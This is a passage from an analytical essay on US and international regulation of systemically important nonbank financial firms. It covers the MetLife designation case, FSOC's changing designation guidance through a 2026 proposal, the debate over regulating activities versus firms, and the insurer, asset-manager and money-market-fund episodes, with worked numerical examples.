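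The third step depends on the kind of cost. If compliance spending left MetLife with less money to pay claims, it would add to the risk. But Prudential's extra compliance spending was tiny for a company of its size. A capital requirement can make a company safer even if it costs shareholders money. If MetLife had to raise $10 billion from shareholders, their returns might fall, but the company would have $10 billion more to absorb losses.

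MetLife's best example has the same problem. Its chief executive told FSOC at the 2014 hearing that the company was considering a breakup if FSOC designated it. In January 2016 it announced plans to separate much of its American retail business, partly because of the designation. This was serious for MetLife, but the failure of a smaller company would probably do less damage.

FSOC also objected that nobody could calculate the costs yet, because the Federal Reserve had not written its standards for insurers, and that MetLife could challenge those standards once they were issued. Collyer answered that FSOC had dismissed cost as irrelevant, as the EPA had done, rather than postponing the question. She also noted that FSOC assumed the benefits of standards that did not yet exist. That criticism is fair, because the benefits of unwritten standards are as hard to know as their costs.

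MetLife said it was not asking for a formal cost-benefit analysis, only for FSOC to consider whether designation might defeat its own purpose. A duty that narrow is easy to defend even under the phrase "risk-related". Collyer's language about harm and good suggests a broader duty to weigh every cost to the company and its customers, which is much harder to justify under that phrase.

### How closely should judges look?

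Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary and FSOC's chair, complained that Collyer had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted", according to JD Supra (2016). Former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker supported FSOC's appeal, as did Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, after whom the law is named.

Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring, two law professors who also filed briefs on its side, offer the fullest defence of FSOC in *Regulation by Threat*. They accept that FSOC cannot identify dangerous companies precisely, but they think its power to designate them works mainly as a threat. A company that knew exactly what would trigger designation could take large risks just short of that point, so uncertainty gives it a reason to stay well away. The threat also encourages other regulators to deal with risks themselves, before the Federal Reserve moves into their territory.

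Schwarcz and Zaring argue that strict judicial review and cost-benefit tests would weaken the threat of designation. They prefer to rely on FSOC's varied membership, its voting rules and political oversight to prevent abuse. They cite GE Capital's sale of its riskier businesses and AIG's reductions as evidence that the threat works.

GE Capital is a good example of this theory, but AIG is a poor one because it had done most of its shrinking before FSOC designated it. The theory also strengthens a designated company's claim to know the rules and get a reasoned decision, because it treats designation as a costly sanction. And the threat of designation deters companies only if they can tell roughly which behaviour makes it more likely.

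Schwarcz and Zaring also describe the ruling as requiring a quantified cost-benefit analysis. Collyer required FSOC to consider cost, but she did not say it had to put a number on every cost and benefit.

The opposing view is that FSOC's task may be incompatible with ordinary judicial review. White (2016) argues in *Too Big for Administrative Law?* that the law requires predictions about rare disasters based on hypothetical worst cases, and that FSOC's decisions probably go beyond what the arbitrary-and-capricious test allows. Macey and Jay (2016) also supported MetLife in *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Experts in Financial Regulation*.

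Such predictions are difficult, as White says, but Collyer's first two grounds did not depend on that difficulty. FSOC had written the standards itself and could have written ones it could meet.

### The appeal that ended without a ruling

The appeals court heard arguments on 24 October 2016, two weeks before Donald Trump won the presidential election. In April 2017 Trump ordered the Treasury to review how FSOC designated companies, and the court later put the case on hold. In January 2018 FSOC and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. The court's only substantial ruling in the litigation came in 2017, on a request by Better Markets to unseal documents.

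The government would have had to overturn all three of Collyer's grounds on appeal to restore the designation, since each was enough to cancel it. Because the appeals court never ruled, her decision stands for MetLife but does not bind other judges. A designated company can sue either in Washington or in the district where it is headquartered, so the next case could easily come before a judge who disagrees with her.

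Several of MetLife's other arguments also remain open. Collyer formally denied the rest of MetLife's motion in her order, but explained in her opinion that she had no need to reach those arguments. MetLife had claimed that FSOC:

- underrated state regulators;
- assumed worse distress than its guidance described, with all of MetLife's insurance subsidiaries failing at once;
- refused to consider regulating risky activities across the whole industry instead;
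- denied MetLife access to the full record and to the confidential versions of earlier decisions;
- violated the Constitution by letting the same officials write the rules, investigate the company and judge its case.

MetLife's strongest complaint about fairness seems to be that it had to argue it was different from Prudential and AIG without seeing the full record of why FSOC had designated them.

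### What Loper Bright would change

On appeal, the government relied partly on Chevron deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it has been consistent.

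This would make little difference to Collyer's first two grounds, which concern FSOC's guidance rather than the law. The government had asked for deference on those grounds too, under a separate rule about agencies' readings of their own regulations. The Supreme Court kept that rule in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) but narrowed it. Judges now defer only if a regulation is still ambiguous after they have tried hard to interpret it, so FSOC would probably do no better on those grounds today.

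The change matters more for the dispute over cost. The government had argued as a fallback that FSOC's narrower reading of "risk-related" was reasonable even if the term could include cost. A judge would now have to choose the better reading. FSOC would still have some room, because the Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can give agencies discretion, and mentioned "appropriate" as a word that does so. A judge might therefore decide what "risk-related" covers, then let FSOC choose among the factors within that limit, provided it gave reasons.

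FSOC has also lost its fallback on likelihood, though its reading of the law may be strong enough to win without one. Its changes of position would not help its case. It adopted a likelihood test in 2019, dropped it in 2023 and proposed to restore it in March 2026, along with a cost-benefit test, according to the Federal Register (2026). FSOC can adopt such tests as policy whether or not the law requires them, but under Collyer's reasoning it would then have to apply them or openly explain why it had stopped.

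Government lawyers might also argue, probably without success, that *Loper Bright* does not fully apply to designations. The Court based that decision on the general law governing agencies, which requires judges to decide all relevant questions of law, whereas Section 113 limits them to deciding whether a designation was arbitrary and capricious. But a designation that rests on a misreading of the law is hard to call reasoned, and Collyer herself interpreted the law when she decided that MetLife was eligible for designation.

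## Why has the United States designated no other nonbank since 2014?

FSOC last designated a company, MetLife, in December 2014. It rewrote its designation guidance in 2019 and again in 2023, and in March 2026 it proposed bringing back most of the 2019 version. Business groups had asked for that in a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), complaining that every administration since 2010 had significantly altered the guidance. But FSOC has designated no company under any of the later versions, strict or lenient, so the wording of the guidance can't fully explain the lack of designations.

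### Three versions of the guidance

FSOC summarised the earlier versions alongside its proposal in the Federal Register.

| | 2019 | 2023 (still in force in July 2026) | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do activities come first? | Yes, with designation only in rare cases | No | Yes, with designation only if other measures fail |
| Does FSOC assess the likelihood of distress? | Yes | No | Yes, but it need not find distress likely |
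| Does FSOC weigh costs and benefits? | Yes | No | Yes, including effects on growth and economic security |
| How much harm must a company threaten? | "Severe damage" to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| How can a company avoid designation? | Reduce the risk during FSOC's review | Reduce the risk during FSOC's review | Take steps that FSOC identifies, generally within 180 days |

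Under the 2019 guidance and the proposal, FSOC first asks existing regulators to deal with a risky activity. If their response is inadequate, FSOC can publish recommendations, which the regulators may ignore. It would consider designating a company only after these steps. The 2023 guidance, as quoted by BlackRock (2026), instead put designation "on equal footing with its other powers".

The proposal also separates a "risk" to financial stability, which could do significant damage to the economy, from a "threat", which could do severe damage. FSOC could act on an activity that poses a risk, but designating a company would require a threat. When FSOC designated its four companies, significant damage was enough. FSOC reasons that the two words should mean different things because they appear in different sections of the Dodd-Frank Act. It has given no figure for either level of damage and has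 asked the public how to tell when damage is severe.

### What the cost-benefit test would involve

Under the proposal, FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. The main benefit is making a crisis less likely or less severe, so FSOC needs some idea of how likely the company is to fail.

Suppose an insurer's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and Federal Reserve supervision would halve the chance of failure. Suppose also that supervision would cost $135 million a year, the amount Prudential said it added to its compliance spending.

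| Chance of failure each year without designation | Yearly benefit of designation | Do benefits exceed costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $250 million | Yes |
| 1 in 3,000 | $83 million | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | $50 million | No |

The answer changes when the chance of failure is about 1 in 1,850. Giant insurers have failed so rarely that nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 3,000 chance. The proposal allows FSOC to use ranges and to rely on qualitative evidence where it can't produce numbers, but a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000 would not settle the question.

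FSOC would also assess the company's chance of distress assuming that markets and the economy were already weak, when distress is more likely than in an ordinary year. To calculate a yearly benefit, FSOC would have to estimate how often such conditions occur.

The cost estimate would still have the gap that came up in the MetLife case, because FSOC would have to decide whether to designate a company before the Federal Reserve writes its standards. For a company that resembles a bank, the proposal suggests using the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets, but it offers no equivalent for an insurer or an asset manager. BlackRock asked FSOC to specify what designation would involve, since otherwise it can't weigh the consequences. The request is reasonable, but FSOC can't meet it alone, because the Federal Reserve would have to say in advance what it would require.

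### What is new in 2026

The proposal mostly restores the 2019 guidance, but it would also add "impediments to economic growth and economic security" to the weaknesses FSOC looks for in the financial system. FSOC describes economic security as the country's ability to preserve its public finances, economic dynamism and access to critical resources and markets. A regulation that holds back growth could therefore count as a risk to financial stability.

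The idea has some merit because a stagnant economy produces more bad loans, but growth is a poor sign of stability in the short run. Mortgage lenders supported growth in 2005 by making loans that failed two or three years later, and a rule against those loans would have looked like an impediment to growth. FSOC also proposes to drop "destabilizing activities" from its list of weaknesses because it considers the term poorly defined and circular, but "impediments to economic growth" is at least as vague.

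A second addition is what one FSOC member called an off-ramp. After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. It would generally expect them to finish within 180 days, but would allow longer if a regulator had to go through a formal procedure first. FSOC doesn't name companies under review, so a company could make the changes without the public learning that it had been a candidate.

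A company like GE Capital could use the off-ramp to avoid designation by cutting its short-term borrowing. That would be cheaper than years of extra supervision, though 180 days is not long to sell a large part of a business. The weakness is that the company could then gradually rebuild its borrowing without being covered by FSOC's yearly reviews. FSOC could open a new review, but only if it noticed the increase.

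FSOC would follow a similar procedure with regulators. It could notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask it to reply by a set date with its planned response and timetable, but the agency could still choose to do little.

The last change could matter in court. In 2023 FSOC put its method for analysing risks, including its definition of a threat, in a separate document called the analytic framework. The proposal would move that material into the guidance and rescind the framework. FSOC's own rule requires it to consult the public before it changes the guidance, but not before it changes the framework. After the move, a future FSOC could not lower the threshold from "severe" damage without a public consultation. The proposal acknowledges that FSOC would also have to explain any departure from the guidance. MetLife won its case partly because FSOC had failed to do that.

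### Why FSOC wants to change course

FSOC voted unanimously to publish the proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, its chair, told the meeting that the four early designations had shown the shortcomings of relying on designation, and that existing regulators usually have the expertise to deal with a risk. In the proposal, FSOC adds that designating one company and not its competitors can shift business between them for reasons unrelated to efficiency. It also acknowledges that starting with activities and weighing costs could delay action against a company when designation would have worked better, and that another change of approach itself creates uncertainty.

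According to the minutes of FSOC's March meeting, several members object to the designation power itself, not just the 2023 guidance. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called designation an ill-advised part of the Dodd-Frank Act that only Congress could fix. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation doubted that rules designed for large banks could work for other kinds of company. Jonathan Gould, who oversees national banks, had helped MetLife contest its designation in 2014 and described the government's conduct as among the worst abuses of power he had seen. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said only that a very high bar was appropriate and consistent with the law.

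William Pulte, the housing finance regulator, argued for leaving nonbank mortgage companies alone because disruptions to them could be disastrous for Americans. But a company whose disruption would be disastrous is close to what section 113 describes.

### Who supports the proposal and who opposes it

The companies that FSOC might designate, and the groups that represent them, support it. BlackRock, an obvious candidate because of its size, argues that an asset manager differs from a bank because clients own the investments and bear the losses, and because the SEC already limits how much funds can borrow and how many hard-to-sell assets they can hold. This is a good argument that BlackRock's own insolvency would do limited damage. It is less reassuring about the risk that many funds sell the same assets at once, which could happen even if their managers were solvent.

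The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, also welcomed the proposal. Its *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require FSOC to consider alternatives before designating a company. ICI's members have good reason to want a law, because the next administration could not undo one by rewriting guidance.

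The opponents include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, which wrote *Comment to FSOC* (2026) together. Another is AFR Education Fund (2026), a nonprofit formed by more than 200 consumer, labour, civil rights and other groups. These opponents want FSOC to use designation against financial risks from climate change, and suggest large property insurers and nonbank mortgage lenders as candidates. They say nonbanks now originate two-thirds of American mortgages.

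Their best objection is that the cost-benefit test favours inaction, because a company can add up its compliance costs but nobody can measure the benefit of avoiding a crisis. They also point out that Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank looked healthy shortly before they failed. The proposal partly addresses this by not requiring FSOC to find that distress is reasonably likely. But a low estimate of that likelihood would still reduce the expected benefits of designation and weaken the case for it.

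They are on weaker ground in claiming that a cost-benefit test is contrary to the law, given the MetLife ruling.

The comment period closed on 14 May 2026. In July, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), staff presented the comments to FSOC, which was still working to finalise the guidance, and described plans for its 2026 annual report. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the September meeting, mentions neither the guidance nor the annual report. FSOC approved its previous annual report on 11 December 2025. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Oversight Council meets, prioritizes reducing burdens and technological risks* (2025), that report had already made growth and economic security the foundations of financial stability. The proposal therefore applied an existing policy to the rules for designation.

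### The committee that never met

FSOC has a committee for nonbank designations, whose charter requires it to meet every quarter. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight found in its July 2026 audit that the committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, when it should have met about 18 times. FSOC explained that it had not identified or selected any company for designation, and that two other committees were monitoring risks in the meantime.

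The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. They reported that FSOC's member agencies thought the 2023 guidance had allowed FSOC to do its job. The agencies' opinion is weak evidence that the guidance works, because they had helped write it and FSOC had not applied it to any company.

The audit was also supposed to judge whether the 2023 guidance could adequately address threats to financial stability. The auditors finished their fieldwork in December 2025, three months before FSOC proposed replacing the guidance, but then declined to reach a conclusion because the process was about to change.

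Because FSOC keeps its reviews secret, it could have brought several companies close to designation and persuaded them to reform. The audit rules out this explanation for the lack of designations if no company was selected in those years, although FSOC could still have applied informal pressure at an earlier stage.

### Explaining twelve years without a designation

| Period | President | Guidance in force | Months |
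|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 – January 2017 | Obama | 2012 | 25 |
| January 2017 – December 2019 | Trump | 2012 | 35 |
| December 2019 – January 2021 | Trump | 2019 | 13 |
| January 2021 – November 2023 | Biden | 2019 | 34 |
| November 2023 – January 2025 | Biden | 2023 | 14 |
| Since January 2025 | Trump | 2023 | 23 |

The Trump administration's opposition is enough to explain the lack of designations while Trump was in office, about half the period, because the Treasury Secretary can block any designation. For most of the past two years, FSOC has operated under its 2023 guidance, which makes designation easier, but it has not designated any nonbank.

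Fear of litigation is a more convincing explanation for the period under Obama. FSOC was defending the MetLife case for nearly all of that time, and a second insurer could have copied MetLife's arguments. Even now, a large company can easily afford to sue, and FSOC can lose a designation over a single flaw in its reasoning. The 2023 guidance fits this explanation, because it dropped the promise to assess the likelihood of a company's financial distress. But officials rarely admit that a lawsuit deterred them, so the evidence is circumstantial.

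The analysis required for a designation was most burdensome under the 2019 guidance, which applied for only about four of the twelve years. That burden may help explain why FSOC designated no nonbank in Biden's first three years. FSOC is small, with a budget of $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, though it also draws on its members' staff.

Biden's appointees replaced the 2019 guidance with 14 months left in office, less than the 17 months that the last stage of MetLife's review and its hearing had taken. They could have rewritten the guidance sooner or started a review under the old version, but did neither, which suggests that designating a company was not a priority for them either.

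FSOC told the auditors that it had no candidates. The state of private credit gives this some support. At the March 2026 meeting, Treasury official Luke Pettit explained why losses on private credit loans were unlikely to reach the banks. Suppose a company worth $100 million borrows $45 million from a private credit fund, and the fund borrows half of that from a bank. The company would have to lose more than three-quarters of its value before the bank lost anything.

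That calculation assumes the company is worth $100 million, and Pettit acknowledged public doubts about how funds value their assets. If it were worth only $60 million, a fall of just over 60% would be enough. Pettit also said that nobody knew exactly how much banks had lent to private credit firms. Evidence that a whole sector is resilient also does little to show whether one very large insurer or mortgage company could do serious harm.

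American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* describes how much FSOC has raised the standard. By 2018 FSOC had released Prudential, which was larger but less leveraged than when it was designated. If the United States now has no candidates, the main reason is probably that FSOC demands stronger evidence than it used to, not that large nonbanks have become harmless.

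## Should regulators single out firms or regulate activities?

International regulators, like FSOC, have shown a preference for starting with activities. They published a list of systemically important insurers and later dropped it, and they twice proposed designating investment funds but never did. These decisions reflect a disagreement about whether crises come mainly from firms that fail or from risky practices that many firms share.

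### The case for regulating activities

Many firms can together create a risk even if none of them is large. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) gives the example of American mortgage lenders before 2008. Many were too small to matter individually, but they had nearly identical business models and made the same kind of bad loan.

Suppose 200 insurers each own $5 billion of corporate bonds, and a wave of downgrades forces each to sell a tenth of its bonds. No regulator would designate a company for owning that amount. Yet together the insurers would sell $100 billion, almost as much as MetLife's entire holding of American corporate securities when FSOC designated it.

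Designating only a few firms also distorts competition. If a designated insurer raises its prices to cover the cost of supervision, customers can buy the same guarantee from a competitor, leaving the economy exposed to as many guarantees as before. Kress and colleagues reply that designation is meant to be unpleasant, to give firms a reason to avoid becoming dangerous. It also offsets the cheap borrowing that a firm enjoys when lenders expect a rescue. This is a good answer when the business moves to firms whose failure would do less harm, but not when the harm depends on how much of a product the whole industry has sold.

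Business can also move to firms that the rules don't cover. In American Banker's *The need for nonbank regulation is a consensus issue for the Fed*, the analyst Karen Petrou argues that when regulators tighten the rules for banks, activity and systemic risk both move to nonbanks. A rule for the activity would still apply after the move, provided some regulator had the power to enforce it.

### The case for singling out firms

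Activities that look safe separately can be dangerous inside one company. Suppose an insurer with $2.5 billion of capital owns $2 billion of an airline's bonds, and another part of the group has sold credit default swaps that insure $3 billion of the same airline's debt. If the airline defaults and its debt loses 60% of its value, the group loses $1.2 billion on the bonds and $1.8 billion on the swaps. Either loss alone would be less than the insurer's capital, but together they exceed it.

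| Position | Amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds owned | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Credit default swaps sold | $3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $5 billion | $3.0 billion |

An insurer could survive a loss on its bonds or on its swaps alone but become insolvent if it suffered both. Separate limits on bond holdings and swaps would not prevent this unless somebody added up the positions. AIG ran the two businesses that drained its cash in 2008, credit default swaps and securities lending, from different subsidiaries.

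Activity rules also require regulators to define the activity in advance. Kress and colleagues argue that there are almost unlimited ways to structure short-term borrowing, since lawyers can turn nearly any sale or lease into a loan. A firm that invents a new form of borrowing can profit from it until regulators extend the rules to cover it, then stop or comply. A supervisor that already oversees the whole group can respond to the new product without waiting for an industry-wide rule.

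One possible solution is to define the activity broadly. The legal scholar Morgan Ricks has proposed treating all short-term borrowing as a form of money creation, so that regulators need not list every variety. Kress and colleagues object that American regulators each cover different varieties, so they would still have to distinguish between them. This objection applies more to how the United States divides up regulation than to Ricks's idea.

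A rule for an activity also does not prepare officials for a firm's failure, because it does not provide a resolution plan or long-term debt to absorb the losses. The Federal Reserve had not supervised Bear Stearns, an investment bank, or AIG before they asked it for help in 2008, and it knew little about who would lose money if they collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the government take over a failing financial company that FSOC never designated, but officials would have to do so without years of preparation.

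The last argument is specific to the United States, where FSOC can only recommend activity rules to other agencies. Those agencies may refuse if they explain why in writing. For some activities, including much of insurance, no federal agency has the power to adopt such rules. Other activities fall under too many agencies. Kress and colleagues count nine federal financial regulators, plus the Treasury, with direct responsibility for cybersecurity at financial firms.

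### Do regulators need both?

Kress and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other, since each deals with risks that the other misses. They want Congress to give a single regulator authority over systemically risky activities across the financial system, and FSOC to keep designating companies in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* also notes that the approaches need not exclude each other. Money and Banking's *FSOC and Systemic Risk* (2017) doubts that activity rules would be enough for firms that can hide risks off their balance sheets.

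The best reply is that regulators can supervise a whole firm without publicly naming it. An insurance supervisor could add up the exposures of every large group it oversees and set stricter requirements for the riskier ones. Kress and colleagues answer that American state regulators are responsible for protecting policyholders, not the financial system, and have little experience with the parts of a group that don't sell insurance. Their objection is specific to those regulators, and better laws could partly fix these problems.

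The argument that the two approaches are complements therefore shows that some supervisor must look at the whole firm, but designation is necessary only where no supervisor already has the duty and the power to do so. Most of the insurers on the global list already had such a supervisor. For a large American nonbank, designation may be the only way to get one at federal level.

### The global list of insurers

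On 18 July 2013 the FSB named nine global systemically important insurers: Allianz, AIG, Generali, Aviva, Axa, MetLife, Ping An, Prudential Financial and the unrelated British company Prudential plc. The FSB's *Global systemically important insurers (G-SIIs) and the policy measures* (2013) required resolution plans, closer supervision of each group as a whole and, later, extra capital.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), the insurance counterpart of the Basel Committee, wrote the scoring method. It used 20 indicators in five categories, as the bank method does, but with very unequal weights. The table applies these weights to two invented insurers.

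| Category | Weight | Large traditional insurer | Smaller insurer with many guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% | 400 | 150 |
| Global activity | 5% | 400 | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | 40% | 150 | 250 |
| Non-traditional and non-insurance activities | 45% | 100 | 400 |
| Substitutability | 5% | 400 | 150 |
| Score with these weights | | 165 | 303 |
| Score with equal weights | | 290 | 220 |

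With equal weights, the large traditional insurer would rank first. The IAIS gave size little weight because a large traditional insurer is in some ways safer than a small one. Its claims come from events such as house fires and car accidents, which are mostly independent of one another and of the financial markets. It collects premiums in advance, and customers cannot demand a payout unless they suffer an insured loss.

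Non-traditional business lacks these protections. Suppose an insurer promises a million customers that their retirement savings of $100,000 each will not lose value. If share prices fall by 20%, the insurer must cover a shortfall of $20 billion, and selling to more customers would have increased the loss instead of spreading the risk. Credit default swaps and securities lending also counted as non-traditional business.

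The FSB also planned to base the extra capital on these activities, which made the list an odd compromise. If the guarantees were the danger, an insurer left off the list that sold the same guarantees on a slightly smaller scale needed capital against them too.

Insurers had a more practical complaint. Experts quoted in *'Opaque and arbitrary' systemic risk methodology frustrates insurers* said the method gave companies no guidance on how to reduce their systemic risk. A bank can work out what would lower its score, but an insurer that can't has much less reason to change its business.

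There was also no global capital standard for insurers, so the IAIS had to create a basic requirement before it could set an extra one. The FSB intended the extra requirement to apply from January 2019 to insurers named in November 2017. But it decided not to publish a new list for 2017, and the extra requirement never took effect.

The list weakened further because the FSB relies on national authorities to enforce its requirements, and by late 2018 none of the three American insurers was still designated in the United States.

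### How the Holistic Framework replaced the list

In 2018 the FSB again named no insurers, pending a new approach from the IAIS. The IAIS adopted its Holistic Framework for systemic risk in November 2019, and the FSB suspended the list. In December 2022 the FSB (2022) discontinued it.

The framework has three parts. National supervisors apply measures against systemic risk across the insurance sector, in proportion to the risk. For example, a large group may have to plan for a sudden demand for cash, while a small car insurer does not. The IAIS also runs an annual Global Monitoring Exercise, in which it uses data from individual insurers and from supervisors to look for activities that are becoming risky across the sector and for risk building up in one company. Supervisors then discuss how to respond. Finally, the IAIS checks whether countries have put the agreed measures into practice.

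Suppose many life insurers start buying loans that are hard to sell. The exercise could reveal the trend even if no insurer held enough to be dangerous alone. If it showed that one insurer held a third of the total, that insurer's supervisor could make it cut back or hold more cash.

The Congressional Research Service describes this as a move toward activities-based regulation, which is only partly right because supervisors still collect data on individual companies and can act against them. The framework mainly removed the public list and the planned capital surcharge. In that respect, it puts into practice the best reply to Kress and colleagues, that supervisors can monitor whole firms without naming them.

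The Holistic Framework's record is harder to judge. Insurancebiz's *FSB endorses the IAIS Holistic Framework and discontinues G-SII identification* reports that, after three years, the IAIS said its members and the FSB's members agreed the framework was more effective than naming insurers. But the IAIS was assessing its own framework, and no giant insurer had failed in those years. The review could show that supervisors had adopted the measures and were collecting better information, but not that the measures would work in a crisis.

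In November 2025 the FSB (2025) reviewed the decision and kept it. The IAIS will continue to send the FSB an annual report on risky trends, concentrations of risk in individual insurers, and supervisors' responses. The FSB no longer has to decide every year whether to name an insurer as systemically important, but it reserved the right to do so publicly and to say which measures it considers necessary.

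The FSB still publishes a list of insurers, but for a different purpose. It covers those that national authorities report as subject to resolution planning, and it grew from 13 insurers in 2024 to 17 in 2025. EconoTimes' *Seven Japanese Insurers Added to FSB Roster, Bringing Total to 24* (2026) reports that all the additions in November 2026 were Japanese companies.

The Financial Stability Board says that being on this list does not imply systemic importance. Yet the guidance it proposed in 2025 would always require resolution planning for an insurer whose failure could significantly affect financial stability. The list will presumably include any systemically important insurers, along with others that have plans for different reasons, and the public can't tell which are which. That may discourage lenders from assuming that a listed insurer is too important to fail, but it also makes it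 harder for outsiders to check whether supervisors are strict enough with the most dangerous ones.

### Why regulators never designated asset managers

The main objection to designating asset managers, which BlackRock made to FSOC, is that the losses fall on clients. Suppose a manager looks after $5 trillion, earns fees of 0.2% a year and has $20 billion of assets of its own. If markets fall by 10%, its clients lose $500 billion, while its annual fees fall from $10 billion to $9 billion. The manager becomes less profitable, whereas a bank that lost 10% of its assets would almost certainly be insolvent. If the manager did go bankrupt, its clients' investments would normally be in separate custody, and another manager could take over.

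A capital surcharge would also achieve little. Even if the manager had to hold another $50 billion, that money would not cover its clients' losses or stop them from withdrawing.

The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that supports FSOC, warned in its 2013 report *Asset Management and Financial Stability* that managers might crowd into the same investments, that funds might borrow too much, and that withdrawals could force funds to sell assets. Fund companies attacked the report for blurring the difference between a manager's assets and its clients', and many feared that designations would follow. In July 2014 FSOC told its staff to concentrate on the industry's products and activities instead.

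The FSB had a similar debate. In January 2014, the FSB and the international body of securities regulators proposed a method for identifying systemically important investment funds, starting with those that managed at least $100 billion. A second proposal in March 2015 added asset managers. Its suggested thresholds included $100 billion on the manager's own balance sheet and $1 trillion of clients' money. The $1 trillion threshold would have covered several large managers whose own failure might have done little damage.

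Fund companies objected that a large fund with no debt could be safer than a small one that borrowed heavily. That July the FSB put aside its method for designating firms until it had studied risky activities in the industry. In 2017 it issued recommendations on matters such as funds' borrowing and ability to meet withdrawals, and it never finished the method.

The objection about clients' money does not rule out the danger of forced sales. Suppose 100 investors each have $1 in a fund with $20 of cash and $80 of bonds. If 30 of them withdraw, the fund pays $20 from its cash and has to raise the other $10 by quickly selling about $11.11 of bonds at a 10% discount. The remaining 70 investors are left with $68.89, or 98.4 cents each, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first.

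This danger comes from letting investors withdraw every day from a fund whose assets are hard to sell, and it exists whoever manages the fund. A rule for all such funds therefore suits the problem better than designating the largest managers. However, a scandal at one manager could still cause withdrawals from many of its funds at once. The closest test of this was in 2014, when the bond manager Bill Gross left PIMCO and investors withdrew about $100 billion from its main fund within a year. Bond markets kept functioning, but they were calm and the fund owned plenty of easy-to-sell assets.

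### What happened to money market funds in March 2020

The clearest American test of regulating activities came after the 2008 run on money market funds. In November 2012, FSOC proposed three possible reforms for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to choose from, which involved letting share prices move with the value of a fund's assets or making funds hold buffers against losses. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner warned that FSOC might designate some fund managers if the SEC did nothing. The SEC adopted weaker rules of its own in 2014.

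Those rules ended the fixed share price of one dollar for funds that lent institutional investors' money to companies and banks. They also allowed a fund to charge for withdrawals, or suspend them, if it could turn less than 30% of its assets into cash within a week.

This limit gave investors a new reason to run. A fund with $100 of assets might be able to turn $38 of them into cash within a week. If investors withdrew $12, it would have $26 of such assets out of $88, or 29.5%. That is below the 30% limit, so the fund could then stop the remaining investors from withdrawing. Investors could watch the percentage fall and leave before it reached 30%.

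When the pandemic reached financial markets in March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion from institutional prime money market funds in two weeks, or 30% of the funds' assets. The Federal Reserve stepped in with emergency lending, as it had in 2008. In 2023 the SEC ended the funds' power to suspend withdrawals when assets convertible to cash within a week fell below the 30% minimum, and it raised that minimum to 50%.

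Designating the largest fund company would probably not have prevented the run, since investors withdrew from this type of fund as a whole. FSOC had chosen the right target, but it could not make the SEC adopt its preferred reforms, and the SEC's rule gave every fund the same weak point. A badly designed rule for an activity can cause a run across a whole industry, rather than trouble at just one firm.

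The episode also supports Schwarcz and Zaring's view that the threat of designation pushes other regulators to act, since Geithner's warning helped produce even the weaker rules. Agencies that believe FSOC will never designate a company can more safely ignore its recommendations.

### Private credit

Regulators now face the same choice with private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. According to the FSB, nonbank finance as a whole, a much broader category, grew twice as fast as banking in 2024 and reached $256.8 trillion. In November 2025 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 leaders that private credit warranted close monitoring, which does not commit regulators to naming firms or to writing rules for the activity.

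In the United States, critics fear that regulators will neither single out firms nor regulate activities. Americans for Financial Reform warns in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) that the proposal would weaken FSOC's authority over private equity and credit firms.

Activity rules seem the better choice for ordinary private credit funds. Their investors usually can't withdraw at short notice, so a run is less likely than at a money market fund. The main concerns are how the funds value their loans and how much they borrow from banks, and both apply across the industry.

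The objection that a manager only invests clients' money does not fully apply to a group that also owns an insurer, because the insurer invests its own assets to meet promises to policyholders. Apollo, one of the largest private credit managers, merged with the life insurer Athene in 2022. Such a group can make a loan, place part of it in a fund that borrows from a bank, and sell the rest to its own insurer. Bank regulators can limit the bank's lending to the fund, the SEC can set rules for the manager, and state regulators can supervise the insurer, but no federal agency has to add up the group's exposure to the same borrowers.

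## Do the lists pick the right firms, and does the extra capital help?

Regulators stopped naming insurers and never named funds, but they still publish a list of banks every year. Most of the banks on it belong there, though governments have also had to step in when banks that were not on it failed. The effect of the extra capital is much harder to measure.

### Two measures based on share prices

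Researchers often check the official list against SRISK and CoVaR, which both use share prices.

SRISK is the capital a bank would lack in a crisis. The usual version assumes that stock markets fall by 40% over six months and estimates how far the bank's shares would drop. It then compares the remaining value of the shares with 8% of the bank's debt and shares combined. The table gives figures, in billions of euros, for two invented banks whose shares would lose half their value.

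| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 900 | 900 |
| Market value of shares today | 120 | 50 |
| Market value in the crisis | 60 | 25 |
| Capital needed | 76.8 | 74 |
| Shortfall (SRISK) | 16.8 | 49 |

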